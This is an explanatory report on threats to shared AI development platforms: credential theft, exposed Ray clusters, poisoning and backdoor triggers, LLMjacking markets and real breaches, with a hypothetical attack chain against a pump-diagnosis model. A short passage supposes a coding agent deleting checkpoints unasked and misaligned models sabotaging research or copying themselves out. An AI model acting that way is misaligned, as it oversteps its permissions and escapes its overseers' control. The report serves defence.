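# Security of shared AI development platforms: unauthorised access, tampering and poisoning

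## What is a shared model development environment, and what in it needs protecting?

A shared model development environment, or shared platform, is a computer system on which several people or organisations store data, write code and train machine-learning models. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its model weights, which are numbers learned from examples during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Teams share platforms mainly because training takes many graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that are too expensive for most groups to buy and leave idle. A tenant is a customer or team whose work the operator should keep separate from everyone else's. A workspace is the part of the platform that one team uses, including its files, jobs and permissions.

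To train a model, researchers need access to the machines that hold its weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that this makes those machines a target, along with the credentials for them, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity to a system.

In a hypothetical project, a company that services pumps for water utilities wants a language model to help its mechanics diagnose faults. It downloads a public model with 70 billion parameters (also called weights) and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A university group contributes annotated fault reports and tests the results. Both groups rent workspaces from a platform operator whose other customers run jobs on the same machines.

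### From raw data to a released model

Work starts in a notebook, a web page where a user writes code in short pieces, runs it on a remote machine and sees each result underneath. The company's data engineer opens one to look through ten years of service records. Normally only the owner and the administrators can read or change a notebook. JupyterHub, open-source software that gives every member of a group a notebook server, comes with sharing switched off. But JupyterHub's *Security Overview* says the software was designed for "semi-trusted" users and that its default configuration does not suit untrusted ones. A company and a university that met last year fall somewhere between the two. Notebooks also end up containing credentials, because people paste in storage keys to get something running. Databricks, which sells a commercial platform, warns that secrets can appear in the logs of the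 shared machines that run its notebooks, and by default it limits who can view those logs.

The cleaned records go into the data store, a large file system or cloud storage service. Project members can usually read it, and the people who prepare the data can change it. On big clusters, the operating systems of the attached machines often check permissions instead of the storage itself. A rogue machine that attaches the file system therefore controls everything on it, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024). The store doesn't need credentials saved among its files, but people still leave keys in saved scripts. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) recommends continuously monitoring every environment for secrets in plain text.

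Training code depends on many free software libraries. A package mirror is an internal copy of public collections of these libraries, which lets jobs install what they need without contacting the internet. Every job can read the mirror, but only administrators should be able to add or replace packages, because a changed package runs inside every job that installs it. The mirror has its own logins, and it is convenient to give everybody the same one. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single mirror credential until July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on that month's breach of Hugging Face, a large public site for models and datasets.

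The company's training engineer then submits the job to the training cluster, a group of GPU machines joined by a fast network. Users enter through a shared login node. A scheduler queues their jobs and starts them on free compute nodes, which read from and write to the data store. Users control their own jobs, but on the login node they can also see each other's commands and submitted jobs, so nobody should type a password into a command. The scheduler is a greater concern because it starts programs for every user and runs with high privileges to do so. NIST warns that in some configurations, anyone with administrator rights on one compute node effectively has them on all the others. Each job also carries credentials for fetching data and saving results. These typically belong to a service account, which is an identity used by a program rather than a person.

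While the job runs, it reports to an experiment tracker, a server that records the settings, scores and output files of every run. The tracker is meant to let colleagues see each other's runs. Users of MLflow, an open-source tracker, can query runs and models that others have logged. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, an administrator has to turn logins on. After that, every user can read everything by default, whoever creates an item manages it, and administrators can do anything. Users may save their passwords in an unencrypted file that only file permissions protect.

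The tracking server holds a more powerful credential than any of its ordinary users. In one common arrangement, the server uses that credential to fetch files from storage for users, so anyone with access to the server can reach the stored files, according to MLflow's *Artifact Stores*. In AWS's instructions for setting up a tracking server, the example role for the server can read and write storage beyond the project's own files, and can create and update entries in the model registry.

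The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of weeks. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common precision, and a checkpoint is much larger if it includes everything needed to resume training. The service account writes to the checkpoint store, and the training engineer and the evaluation jobs read from it. The storage key is the credential that matters, and it is often kept in the job or the tracker. Old checkpoints accumulate. When someone deletes a run in MLflow, its files stay in storage until someone runs a separate clean-up command, so weights that the team believes it has deleted may still be there to copy.

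Evaluation jobs load a checkpoint and measure it on test tasks. They carry credentials to read the weights and test questions and to write scores to the tracker. Whoever writes the tests can change them. If the model under test writes code, the job may also run that code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has required stronger isolation for such workloads since the summer of 2026. Isolation is technical separation that stops one user's code from reaching another's data or the host machine.

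A checkpoint that passes goes into the model registry, where the team gets approved versions. The mechanics' software loads whichever version is labelled "current" there, so anyone with write access to the registry nearly controls the product. The registry server also needs a storage key. In MLflow, users need edit permission to publish a new version, but they can look up where a model's files are with the read permission that everyone has by default. Hugging Face, which companies can also use privately, lists four roles in *Access control in organizations*. A "read" member can only view repositories, a "contributor" can create repositories and change only those, a "write" member can change or delete any repository in the organisation, and an "admin" can also manage members. An organisation can keep teams apart by applying the same roles to separate groups of repositories, as Hugging Face's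 *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* explains.

### Who may do what in the example

The pump project has six relevant people or human roles, one service account and one AI coding agent. The agent is a program, built on a language model, that edits and runs code by itself. All training, test and evaluation jobs run under the service account.

| Identity | May read | May write |
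|---|---|---|
| Data engineer (company) | Service records, fault reports | Training data |
| Training engineer (company) | Training data, tracker, checkpoints | Training code, job settings |
| Release manager (company) | Tracker, checkpoints, registry | Model registry |
| Doctoral student (university) | Fault reports, tracker, registry | Fault reports, evaluation code |
| Professor (university) | Fault reports, tracker, registry | List of university members with access |
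| Platform administrator (operator) | Everything | Everything, including permissions and the package mirror |
| Service account | Training data, fault reports, package mirror, original weights, checkpoints | Checkpoints, tracker |
| AI coding agent | Code, tracker, job logs | Draft code changes, short test jobs |

Several identities can reach more than these permissions suggest. The doctoral student has no right to read the company's training data, but writes evaluation code that runs as the service account, which can read all of it. The training engineer approves the coding agent's changes before a full run, but the agent's short test jobs start without approval and also run with the service account's rights. An intruder who took over either identity would gain the same access. Credentials left in notebooks and logs also make it easier to move from one compromised account or machine to others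 in the same network, which is called lateral movement.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*Security & Privacy*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines machine-learning security to cover data, models and infrastructure. The definition is based on the three goals that security specialists use for any computer system.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something. The pump project loses it if someone steals a copy of the fine-tuned weights. The thief could be an outsider with a stolen credential or an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. The copy has to leave the platform's network, which is called egress, but transferring 140 gigabytes takes only about twenty minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The original stays in place, so the company may not notice the theft, and it cannot take the copy back.

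Integrity means that only authorised changes happen. If someone edits a few hundred fault reports to name the wrong bearing as the cause, a model trained on them learns the error and repeats it to mechanics. Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. If the bad advice appears only when a chosen signal is present, such as a particular pump serial number, the model has a backdoor and the signal is its trigger.

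Availability means that authorised users can access the system when they need it. For example, someone could halt a training run by deleting its checkpoints or filling the disk, leaving the GPUs idle while the rent continues. Users can also cause such problems by accident. Listing a directory with millions of files can overload a cluster's file system, and NIST notes that operators often do not back up user data by default, so one mistaken deletion can be permanent.

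### What differs from ordinary software development

A software company also has shared servers, valuable files and careless staff, but when a programmer changes a program, a colleague can read the changed lines. Booth and colleagues point out that the boundary between code and data is blurred in AI systems, because weights and training examples determine what a model does, much as code would. A full fine-tune can change all 70 billion of a model's weights at once, and nobody can read the result to see what it will do. The source code that defines the model can still be reviewed and kept under version control. The weights, however, exist only after training, and Booth and colleagues concede that developers cannot track every aspect of how the data and the training produced them.

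Much of the data comes from strangers. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and 1.5 million datasets, and even a modest project draws on many of them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes a set of about 118,000 training examples, assembled from well over a dozen sources to teach models to reason in Greek. Commercial language models generated a large part of the text. A model's provenance is a checkable record of the data, code and earlier weights that went into it. For a model trained on a corpus like this one, that record would have to cover other people's collections and other companies' models.

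GPUs are expensive enough to change how people treat security. According to NIST, operators spend nearly all of their money on speed, few can afford a spare cluster, and users tolerate protection only as long as it doesn't slow their work much. Protection can also take considerable computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models in training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

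The cost of GPUs also limits how often a team can repeat a run, and repetition is what it would need to notice a small change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and altered only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. For weeks the pair had been reading meaning into differences smaller than that. They then worked out how many runs of each version, *n*, a fair comparison would take:

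*n* ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × *σ* / *Δ*)²

Here *σ* is the spread between identical runs (4.4 points in their case) and *Δ* is the difference to detect. The two constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real difference. Detecting a 6.3-point gap takes about 11 runs of each version, which is more than they had the resources for. A 3.2-point gap takes about 40, and a one-point gap around 400.

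Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, and a 70-billion-parameter model might well vary less. But the problem also occurs outside Greek. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tune of a one-billion-parameter model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed, although fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful than its original. *MARO* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that reported improvements on small benchmarks can be indistinguishable from the variation between runs.

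Averages hide more problems than narrow measurements do. In all three Greek runs, the models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, even in the run whose score collapsed. If poisoned fault reports lowered the pump model's overall accuracy by two points, the team would probably attribute the drop to an unlucky random seed. A test specifically on bearings could reveal the damage, but only if someone thought to write it.

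## Who might attack it, and what can each attacker do?

A threat model lists possible attackers, what each one wants and what each can do. On a shared platform, sorting attackers by the access they start with helps because that access determines which barrier they meet first. Someone without an account has to get past the login page, while an administrator already has access.

### Seven attackers

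An outsider without an account starts with whatever the platform exposes to the internet, plus the names of some staff. Most want something they can sell, hold to ransom or use for free, such as GPU time. The login is their first barrier, and its strength depends on the habits of the people who use it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, which the software's vendor had fixed more than two years earlier.

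An attacker may be another tenant, a customer with a paid account who may run their own code on the operator's machines. The attacker can rent such an account or take over one that belongs to a harmless customer. They want to get another customer's data, model weights or credentials. Because they are already logged in, the first barrier is the isolation between customers.

An outside contributor needs no account, because someone on the team downloads the contributor's file. Outside contributors include people who publish models and datasets and volunteers who maintain software libraries. A malicious contributor may want to run code inside many organisations at once, or to change how those organisations' models behave. The first barrier is whatever check the team makes before using the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that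 specialists at a 2025 workshop rated attacks through open-source software as feasible for attackers of every skill level.

An ordinary insider has an account and a legitimate reason to use it. Insiders may want to take work to a new employer, make money or settle a grievance. Their own permissions are the first limit on what they can do. An outsider who steals an insider's credential has the same permissions, which is why RAND argues that measures against insiders also work against impostors.

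An administrator can have the same motives and is a better target for bribery or blackmail. Permissions don't help, since the administrator sets them. The first barrier is a second person's approval, if the platform requires it for sensitive actions.

Suppliers sell or run something the team depends on, such as the platform, its chips or its monitoring software. They get access through updates and maintenance. Few suppliers want to harm their customers, but an attacker who compromises a supplier can reach all of its customers. The buyer's first defence is to test what arrives. Tampering with hardware is much harder than tampering with software, because it requires physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer.

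A state can start from any of these positions by renting an account, bribing an administrator, placing a candidate in a job or pressuring a supplier. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect states to want the most capable models for themselves, or to want to keep them from rivals. The state's route determines which barrier it meets first, and the defender should assume that this barrier will fail. RAND therefore recommends four independent layers of security against the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies, and eight against their top-priority operations.

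The company in the pump example has no frontier model to steal, but its customers might interest a state. In October 2026 the US non-profit MITRE added attacks on American water utilities to ATT&CK, its catalogue of hacking methods and campaigns (*Updates*, 2026).

| Attacker in the pump project | Starts with | Likely aim | First barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Login page, staff names from a press release | Storage keys, ransom, free GPU time | Login |
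| Another tenant | Its own jobs on the same machines | Service records, the service account's credentials | Isolation between jobs |
| Outside contributor | Control of a library that the training code installs | Running code as the service account | Review before the library enters the package mirror |
| Ordinary insider (training engineer changing jobs) | Training data and checkpoints | A copy of the fine-tuned weights | Limits on egress |
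| Administrator (at the operator) | Everything | Weights or data to sell | A second person's approval, if required |
| Supplier (of monitoring software) | Updates that run on every machine | In a compromised update, access to all the operator's customers | Testing before installation |
| State | Any of the above | Wrong advice to mechanics at water utilities | Depends on the route |

Real attacks usually combine several steps. An outsider might trick the doctoral student into giving up a password, then use the student's evaluation code to reach the company's training data. The attack would appear in the operator's records as a test run by the student.

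### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

An amateur and an intelligence agency can both start at the login page, so a threat model also needs to rate how capable each attacker is. Much of the later work on AI security uses the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and built the scale in four steps.

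It defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind an attack. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen credentials to bribery and military takeover. A vector made the list if it had worked in a real attack on some digital system, if most experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

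The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class against an average technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Finally, RAND assigned defences to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, placing each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so defences against them appear only in SL4 and SL5.

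| Class | Roughly comparable to | What the matching level should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: amateurs and untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional with existing tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but significant access | SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders |
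| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, espionage and physical operations, one year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state resources | SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 was already enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The feasibility scores are rough averages of such opinions.

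A company's claim to meet SL2 also doesn't cover attacks by its own staff, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND wrote the scale for AI companies that protect their own models, and none of its five attacker classes describes a customer with an account on the same machines. Even with an amateur's budget, such a customer is already past barriers that an OC1 attacker would have to cross.

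### Work on SL5 since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, later proposed a national programme to achieve it.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, started work in March 2025. That May, its co-lead described in *Security* a group of about 40 people from different parts of the industry who wanted to make SL5 an option for American AI companies within three years (Thiergart, 2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports over 50 participants. By March 2026, when the group published a first draft of its standard, its technical side alone had 100 people.

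The draft's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, companies will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more inside the company than as a product. Much of what they require doesn't exist yet. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and the group doesn't know whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

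In another RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. They list 44 attack vectors, most from the earlier report. The six new ones include looking over someone's shoulder and getting former employees to talk. Copying the pump model means moving 140 gigabytes, whereas someone can give away a good training technique in a conversation at a party. The specialists they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal something by accident. A company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights might reasonably protect them at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

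### MITRE ATLAS

RAND's scale describes how strong an attacker is. Security teams can look up what attackers do in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue that MITRE started in 2020. In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics.

An attack on the pump project might go through eight of them:

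1. Reconnaissance: the attacker reads the university group's publications to find out which public model the project uses.
2. Initial Access: a stolen password opens the doctoral student's account.
3. Discovery: the attacker looks around to see which systems the account can reach.
4. Credential Access: an old notebook contains a storage key.
5. Lateral Movement: the key leads to the experiment tracker and the checkpoint store.
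6. Collection: the attacker gathers the fault reports and the latest checkpoint.
7. AI Attack Staging: the attacker prepares altered fault reports that will poison the next version of the model.
8. Impact: the retrained model gives mechanics bad advice.

An attacker who only wanted a copy of the model would go from Collection to Exfiltration, the tactic of getting data out. Attackers can skip, repeat or reorder stages.

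MITRE added Lateral Movement to the list in October 2025, five years after the catalogue began. Its description fits shared platforms closely, since it lists model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as possible targets. MITRE also labels techniques "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized" by how well established they are. For example, searching a company's technical blogs for clues is "Feasible", while collecting public models and datasets for use in an attack is "Realized". Users can filter the catalogue by these labels, which helps a small team decide what to deal with first.

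MITRE now updates ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks, every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one joint project with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. NIST is revising its own taxonomy and is taking comments on the draft until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on attacks against AI agents.

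ATLAS doesn't list how many people or how much money a technique takes, so a team can't use it to work out how much defence is enough. A team can use RAND's scale for that, but only for theft. RAND considered organising its attack vectors with ATLAS but decided against it, to focus on stolen weights and spare readers the extra terminology. Its 38 vectors don't include data poisoning, which ATLAS covers. A team that runs a shared platform needs both ATLAS and RAND's scale, and has to add other tenants to the list of attackers itself.

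### How AI changes the list

AI has made attacks cheaper and more persistent. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described incidents in which AI agents searched organisations' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some of the attacks took services offline or gave the attackers a foothold. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used common tools. However, attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, using open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The October release of ATT&CK also includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

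This matters for how to read RAND's scores, which estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. Repeated attempts on one platform aren't really independent, because a single update can block all of them. The formula fits better when an agent tries the same trick on a hundred organisations and its owner doesn't mind which one it gets into.

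RAND's attacker classes also depend on how many people work on an attack and for how many weeks, and an AI agent can now do some of that work. Someone with $1,000 can probably sustain an attack that would have taken a professional weeks in 2024, so SL1 may no longer be enough against amateurs. Agents help most with exploiting leaked credentials and badly configured systems and with sending deceptive messages, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already found to be within reach of the weakest attackers. These attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes, and an agent that can search without a break will find more of them. Agents are less useful for bribing an administrator or planting a chip.

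AI agents now also have their own accounts, which makes them targets. According to MITRE, agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, to find the techniques attackers most depend on. An agent can also leak information when nobody is attacking it. For example, a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show one team's restricted work to another team that asks an innocent question.

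An agent might also do something nobody asked for. If one of the pump project's test jobs failed because the disk was full, the coding agent might use the service account's rights to delete old checkpoints. No one would have broken in, and the logs would show an authorised account acting within its permissions. Thiergart and colleagues consider a more serious version, in which a model sabotages research or copies itself out of the company, either because an attacker has compromised it or because it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). They class this as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their draft contains no measures specifically against misaligned models, though they argue that defences against states would also address much of that threat.

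### Does the focus on theft neglect tampering?

Critics can object that RAND's scale has drawn attention to theft when, at least for projects like this one, tampering is the greater danger. The pump company started from a public model, so a thief would gain only the fine-tuning, but someone who altered the model could damage pumps at every utility that relied on it. The changes can be very small. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes giving a capable model hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside it, although AI agents could detect the edits.

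RAND deliberately limited its report to theft. It acknowledged that integrity and availability matter too, but argued that weights were the most valuable thing to protect and easier to protect than training data, much of which comes from public sources. Its defenders can add that many of the same measures help against both theft and tampering, since an intruder who can't log in can't copy or change the weights.

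That reply is only partly right, because reading and writing are different permissions and some of the strongest protections against theft work by restricting outgoing data. A strict limit could make stealing 140 gigabytes take months, but it wouldn't stop someone from editing a few hundred fault reports, which requires sending almost no data out.

Other threat models have covered tampering from the start. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat, to the whole life of a machine-learning system. STRIDE lists tampering separately from information disclosure. Work on SL5 has also moved towards covering tampering. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and they require companies to quarantine all outside data until automated checks and a human reviewer have cleared it.

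So the objection is right about the 2024 scale and about the 2026 extension to algorithmic insights, which still deals mainly with confidentiality. It is much weaker against the draft SL5 standard. But the value of a requirement to screen data depends on the screening methods, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available ones are not sufficient against sophisticated attackers.

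## How do intruders get into shared workspaces?

Most publicly documented cases follow one of four routes: leaked or stolen credentials, services left open to the internet, flaws in the platform's own software, or faulty sign-in between connected services. Criminals have used the first two on a large scale. The cases below for the other two come from researchers testing how far they could get. An attacker can also hide code in a model or dataset file and wait for someone on the team to open it.

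### Leaked and stolen credentials

An intruder with a valid key can get in without breaking through any defences. Keys often leak when someone uploads a script with a real key still in it to GitHub, a large site for storing and sharing code. Deleting the key from the script later doesn't help much, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of every file.

In 2023 the security company Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens that people had left in public view. It found 1,681 that still worked, which gave access to accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 allowed writing, including 77 that allowed it in an organisation's repositories. Lasso could have altered Meta's Llama 2 models, for example. A thief with a read token can copy private models and datasets. A write token is more dangerous because its holder can replace a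 public model that thousands of other projects download. It is not known whether anyone else found the tokens before Lasso did.

An intruder misused internal credentials at Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes open models for more than 10,000 customers. The company noticed the misuse on 6 October 2026. The intruder had reached evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts and read the jobs' environment variables, which are settings that a program picks up when it starts. Customers had stored keys and tokens there so that the jobs could use other services. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the company at first had no evidence that the intruder had touched customers' models or datasets.

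By 9 November, after investigating with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks now said that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training runs or partial copies of finished models. The difference matters to customers because a checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as useful as the final model, while half of a model's weights may be useless.

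A second breach came after Fireworks had spent more than two weeks dealing with the first. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder went through the provider to those machines and ran a job on them, which exposed more customer data, as Greig reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. A customer who had carefully checked the security of Fireworks' main service would have learned little about this route, which ran through another company's systems to machines that customers never use.

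Fireworks has linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, but it hasn't said how the group got the internal credentials. It has since revoked credentials and service accounts, removed unneeded permissions and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading some datasets themselves, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin.

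Three customers have traced their own security incidents to Fireworks. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and on 7 October someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there without triggering Uber's alerts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of traces, the records of what its coding agents had done. Some traces still contained credentials. On 29 October, Cursor's marketplace for add-ons served a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours. David attributes the tampering to the credentials in the traces, but cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents.

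Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant stolen. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion deleted everything it kept at Fireworks on 4 November, but this could not remove any copies already taken. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved.

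Fireworks says it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its model-serving systems, which store neither by default. That default did little to protect Notion, whose transcripts were in a stored dataset that Notion used to classify how its customers work with AI. A promise not to retain data usually covers only particular services, so customers need to know which of their files it doesn't cover.

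Platforms that test AI models attract intruders because they collect many access keys. In May 2026, hackers got into an AWS account belonging to Braintrust, a platform for evaluating AI systems. They probably obtained the keys that customers use to call AI models, SecurityWeek reported, and Braintrust asked customers to replace them.

### The market for stolen access

A key that gives access to an AI model is easy to sell. Security specialists call the theft of such access LLMjacking, after "large language model". Fireworks describes its own breaches as part of a series of these attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport.

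The thieves start with a model key, a service account's key, a GitHub token or an active login session. They use it to look for more credentials and wider permissions in the victim's cloud account, then run models at the victim's expense. In several cases the victim had never used the cloud provider's language models and the thieves switched the service on themselves, so even a company with no AI project can be billed for AI.

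Muncaster reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) that some groups now specialise in breaking in and others in selling access. The sellers run gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", that pool stolen keys and use them to pass on customers' requests. If a victim cancels one key, the gateway can switch to another.

Intruders can run up large bills quickly. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and one intruder made over 500,000 calls to a model in less than eight hours. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes a gateway that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, which was possible because others were paying for the usage. It left one company with almost $1 million in costs, equal to the price of more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

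These figures come from victims whose losses were serious enough for Mandiant to get involved, so they are weak evidence about a typical case. However, there is clearly demand for underground access to AI. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes Poison Claude, a service whose operators accidentally exposed part of their own system. The service had nearly 900 active users.

One intruder created and deleted a series of short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. Anyone who can create service accounts may well be able to read training data too, and for a team that trains models, that may be a bigger problem than the bill. Google recommends a spending cap, which would limit the charges but would not stop the intruder from copying a dataset.

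### Services left open to the internet

Sellers of stolen access can get in without a stolen key when a development server or model interface doesn't require a login. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes how these sellers find such systems with Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines. They test what they can do on each one and then sell access to it.

Ray is the best-known example of an open service on a training platform. It is open-source software, developed mainly by Anyscale, that spreads a computation over many machines, and teams use it to train and run models. Users send jobs to a Ray cluster through a web interface, which for years had no login. The lack of a login is convenient on a closed network, but if the interface is reachable from the internet, it lets any stranger submit a job that runs with whatever credentials the cluster has.

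In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported an attack campaign, which it named ShadowRay, that had been under way since at least September 2023. The attackers had compromised hundreds of clusters and used many of them to mine cryptocurrency. The clusters also held database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack. An intruder with this access could also have changed a model during training, though the mining is much better documented.

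Anyscale, which develops Ray, already knew about the missing login. Researchers had reported several flaws in the software in 2023, and Anyscale fixed all but this one, which it disputed. It argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, so the ability to run code can't be a bug. The documentation told operators to keep clusters on a trusted network, which Anyscale considered the security boundary.

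Oligo's main reply was that many scanning tools didn't report the flaw because the public vulnerability database listed it as disputed. A team could run its scanner every week and never find out that its cluster accepted jobs from strangers. The "shadow" in the campaign's name refers to the flaw going unreported.

Anyscale has a point about the label, because a patch that stopped Ray from running submitted code would make it useless, and operators who followed the documentation were safe from outsiders. But a login would have blocked strangers while still letting users run their code. Hundreds of operators had also plainly missed the warning in the documentation, and a trusted network is a weak boundary on a shared platform, where another tenant may already be inside it.

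Anyscale later released a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside, and in late 2025 Ray added an optional token-based login. Around the same time, Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used Ray's own functions to spread from one cluster to others. The attackers limited how much processing power their mining programs used so that operators would be less likely to notice. Despite two years of publicity, the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had grown from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign to more than 230,000 by Oligo's count, though these servers weren't necessarily compromised.

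A developer can also leave a login out of just one part of a program by mistake. In June 2026, IBM (2026) warned of such a gap in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. Someone without an account could read data from another person's job or cancel it if they had the job's identifier. IBM treated this as an ordinary flaw and told users to install the corrected version. Ray's operators had no such update when the first attacks began.

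### Flaws in the platform's software

A login helps only if the software also enforces access rules. Much machine-learning software was first built for a few colleagues to share experiments, but companies now use it to separate people who shouldn't see each other's work.

*Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), one of the security company JFrog's reports on AI development software, counts 22 flaws in 15 projects. Several of them let users gain more access than they had been given. In Weave, a toolkit for tracking AI applications, a user with few permissions could read files anywhere on the server, including one that might contain an administrator's key. In ZenML, which manages training pipelines, a user with view-only access could become an administrator.

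Mage AI, a tool for building data pipelines, had a similar flaw. If an administrator deleted a guest's account while the guest was logged in, the software gave the guest high privileges, including the ability to run commands on the server. In the pump project, removing the doctoral student's account at the end of the degree could have given the student more access than before.

JFrog's results show that the flaws existed, but not that criminals used them. The projects were open source, so outsiders could inspect them easily. Commercial platforms may have fewer such flaws, or fewer people may have looked for them.

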